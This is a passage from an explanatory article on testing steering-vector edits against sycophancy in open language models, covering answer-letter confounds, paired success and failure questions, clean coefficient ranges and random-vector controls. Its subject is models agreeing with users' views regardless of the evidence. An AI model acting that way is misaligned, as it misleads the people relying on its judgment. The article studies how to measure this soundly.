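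Yang and colleagues traced the result to the answer letters. In SmolLM3, adding the vector raised the log odds of A over B by an average of 3.5, and subtracting it lowered them by 3.4, whichever answer matched the user's view. Suppose the probability of the sycophantic answer starts at 83%, or log odds of 1.6, on every question. A push of 3.5 toward A raises it to 99% where that answer is A and lowers it to 13% where it is B. If the sycophantic answer is A on half the questions, the average falls to 56%, and an equal push toward B gives the same average. Balancing the letters therefore doesn't prevent the drop, because a probability of 83% has much more room to fall than to rise.

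Swapping the two options showed that most of the vector's effect came from their wording. In 200 of the 300 questions, A was "Agree" and B was "Disagree". After the swap, adding the vector lowered the log odds of A by 1.4 instead of raising them by 3.5. If the effects of letter and wording add, about 2.5 of the original 3.5 came from the wording and 1 from the letter. The vector mostly made SmolLM3 favor "Agree", even for users whose view called for "Disagree".

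Besides pushing the model toward one answer, steering in either direction must have weakened the link between the user's opinion and the model's answer. On a balanced set, equal pushes toward A should cancel when we average log odds instead of probabilities. Yet the average log odds of the sycophantic answer fell by 2.4 when the researchers subtracted the vector and by 1.9 when they added it. In Tülu, the average push toward a letter was close to zero, but the sycophantic answer still became less likely with either sign.

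When Yang and colleagues steered only the model's turn and not the user's message, most of the letter push disappeared. The remaining effects in SmolLM3 and Tülu had the expected signs but were small. Adding the vector changed the log odds by +0.06 and +0.13, respectively, and subtracting it changed them by −0.11 and −0.37. OLMo showed no effect in the expected direction.

### Asking each question both ways

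Swapping options is one way to separate an edit's effect on a judgment from its effect on a particular answer. Reversing the question is another. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. These inverted pairs covered 60 everyday and professional scenarios. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the two answers in percent, the pair's Skew is

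Skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻).

A consistent model has a Skew of zero, and measuring Skew doesn't require knowing the true probability or guessing in advance which way the model leans. Fourteen models had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 to +16.6, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative averages of −5.1 and −7.7. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly and the Skew disappeared.

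A positive Skew means the model gives high numbers to whichever outcome the question names, so the name "optimistic" is misleading. The formula simplifies to s⁺ + s⁻ − 100, which stays the same if the two answers are swapped. A model that puts success at 70% and failure at 30% when both are equally likely is optimistic, but its Skew is zero.

Cho and Koshiyama's breakdown supports this reading. GPT-5.4-mini's answers averaged 7.3 points above 50 for success and 5.8 points above 50 for failure. In a smaller test with different questions, the Skew was positive for questions about opportunities and risks because models rated both as significant. It was negative for questions about whether to act because most models were reluctant to recommend either acting or not acting.

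Half the difference between the two answers, (s⁺ − s⁻)/2, measures the lean toward success. It was +0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini and −2.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An engineer would need the true probabilities to judge whether either lean is justified, but can test an edit without them by comparing the same scenarios with and without a pressure.

Suppose a grader estimates the chance that an essay deserves to pass and, separately, the chance that it deserves to fail.

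| | Pass | Fail | Sum minus 100 | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 60 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Flattering note | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Flattering note, with edit | 65 | 15 | −20 | 25 |

The edit lowered both answers by 10 points but removed none of the flattery, since the grader favors the essay as much as before. Someone who asked only about passing would wrongly conclude that the edit had removed two thirds of it. Buchan's paired topics provide a similar check for sycophancy, since a push toward "no" lowers agreement with both sides.

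### Matching strength and headroom

A coefficient that works well with one sign may break the model with the other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, handle this by measuring what they call the clean directional range. They steered seven open models along directions for 20 behavioral patterns, such as how organized a model is or how willing it is to take financial risks. For each layer, they considered ranges of coefficients from a negative value c₋ to a positive value c₊. They kept a range only if fewer than 1% of the answers within it were unreadable, both on average and at the worst coefficient. The clean range is the largest value of

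A(c₊) − A(c₋)

among those that remain, where A is the share of answers that show the behavior.

Without the 1% rule, some early layers seemed to give strong two-way control because one side of the range was producing broken text. A model that has stopped making sense also stops agreeing with the user, so the damage would register as a success on a sycophancy test.

The clean range still combines both signs into a single number, and one sign can supply most of it. Averaged over models and behaviors, the share of answers showing the behavior was 21.3% without steering, 82.7% at the positive end and 9.6% at the negative end. The positive side therefore accounts for 61 of the 73 percentage points between the two ends. Reporting the changes on each side of zero separately would show this imbalance.

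Headroom explains some of the gap, since a rate of 21.3% can't fall by 61 points. Converting the averages to log odds gives a rise of 2.9 and a fall of 0.9, so the positive side is about three times as strong rather than five times. The rest could reflect a real asymmetry, or coefficients of different sizes at the two ends. A fair comparison would use coefficients of equal size within the clean range, on questions where the unpressured answer starts near the middle of the scale. The two pressures should also shift the log odds by similar amounts. Rates still matter, because users see only the answers, and a large shift in log odds may never change an answer.

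A change in what an edit does can be easy to miss even when the answers are readable. Liu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward being less organized in a scenario about unpacking groceries. With a vector built from the reasons for each choice, the model answered that it would leave the bags packed because that felt flexible and spontaneous. With a vector built from the final answers, it made the same choice because it didn't want to make the effort. A test that recorded only the choice would have treated the two edits as equivalent.

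### Random vectors and good evidence

Steering with a random vector of the same length as the steering vector shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model. Yang and colleagues included this control when they steered at layer 15 on 20 open-ended prompts. An AI judge scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100.

| Model | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Three random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
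| SmolLM3 3B | +26.5 | −6.2 | +1.5 to +7.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +7.2 | −7.2 | −6.2 to −1.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +27.0 | −7.8 | −1.5 to +3.0 |

The increases in SmolLM3 and Tülu are far larger than those from any random vector. OLMo's changes are equal in size, at +7.2 and −7.2 points, but one random vector lowered its score by 6.2 points. The decrease may therefore be mostly disruption, in which case only the increase depends on the vector's direction. A crossed test should also run random vectors on all three kinds of prompt, because disruption could weaken both pressures and be mistaken for sign symmetry.

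These prompts all ask the model to endorse a dubious belief, plan or piece of work, so a vector that increases agreement in general would raise the score as much as one that controls sycophancy. Adding prompts in which the user is right would distinguish the two vectors.

The crossed test needs such cases in both directions. Alongside the bare flattering and hostile notes, the engineer can include notes that point out something the grader can check, such as a correct proof it had marked wrong, which should raise the mark, or a quotation that doesn't appear in the cited source, which should lower it. An edit that makes the grader ignore every note would remove the entire effect of flattery and hostility and have a transfer ratio of 1, but it would fail on both kinds of checkable note.
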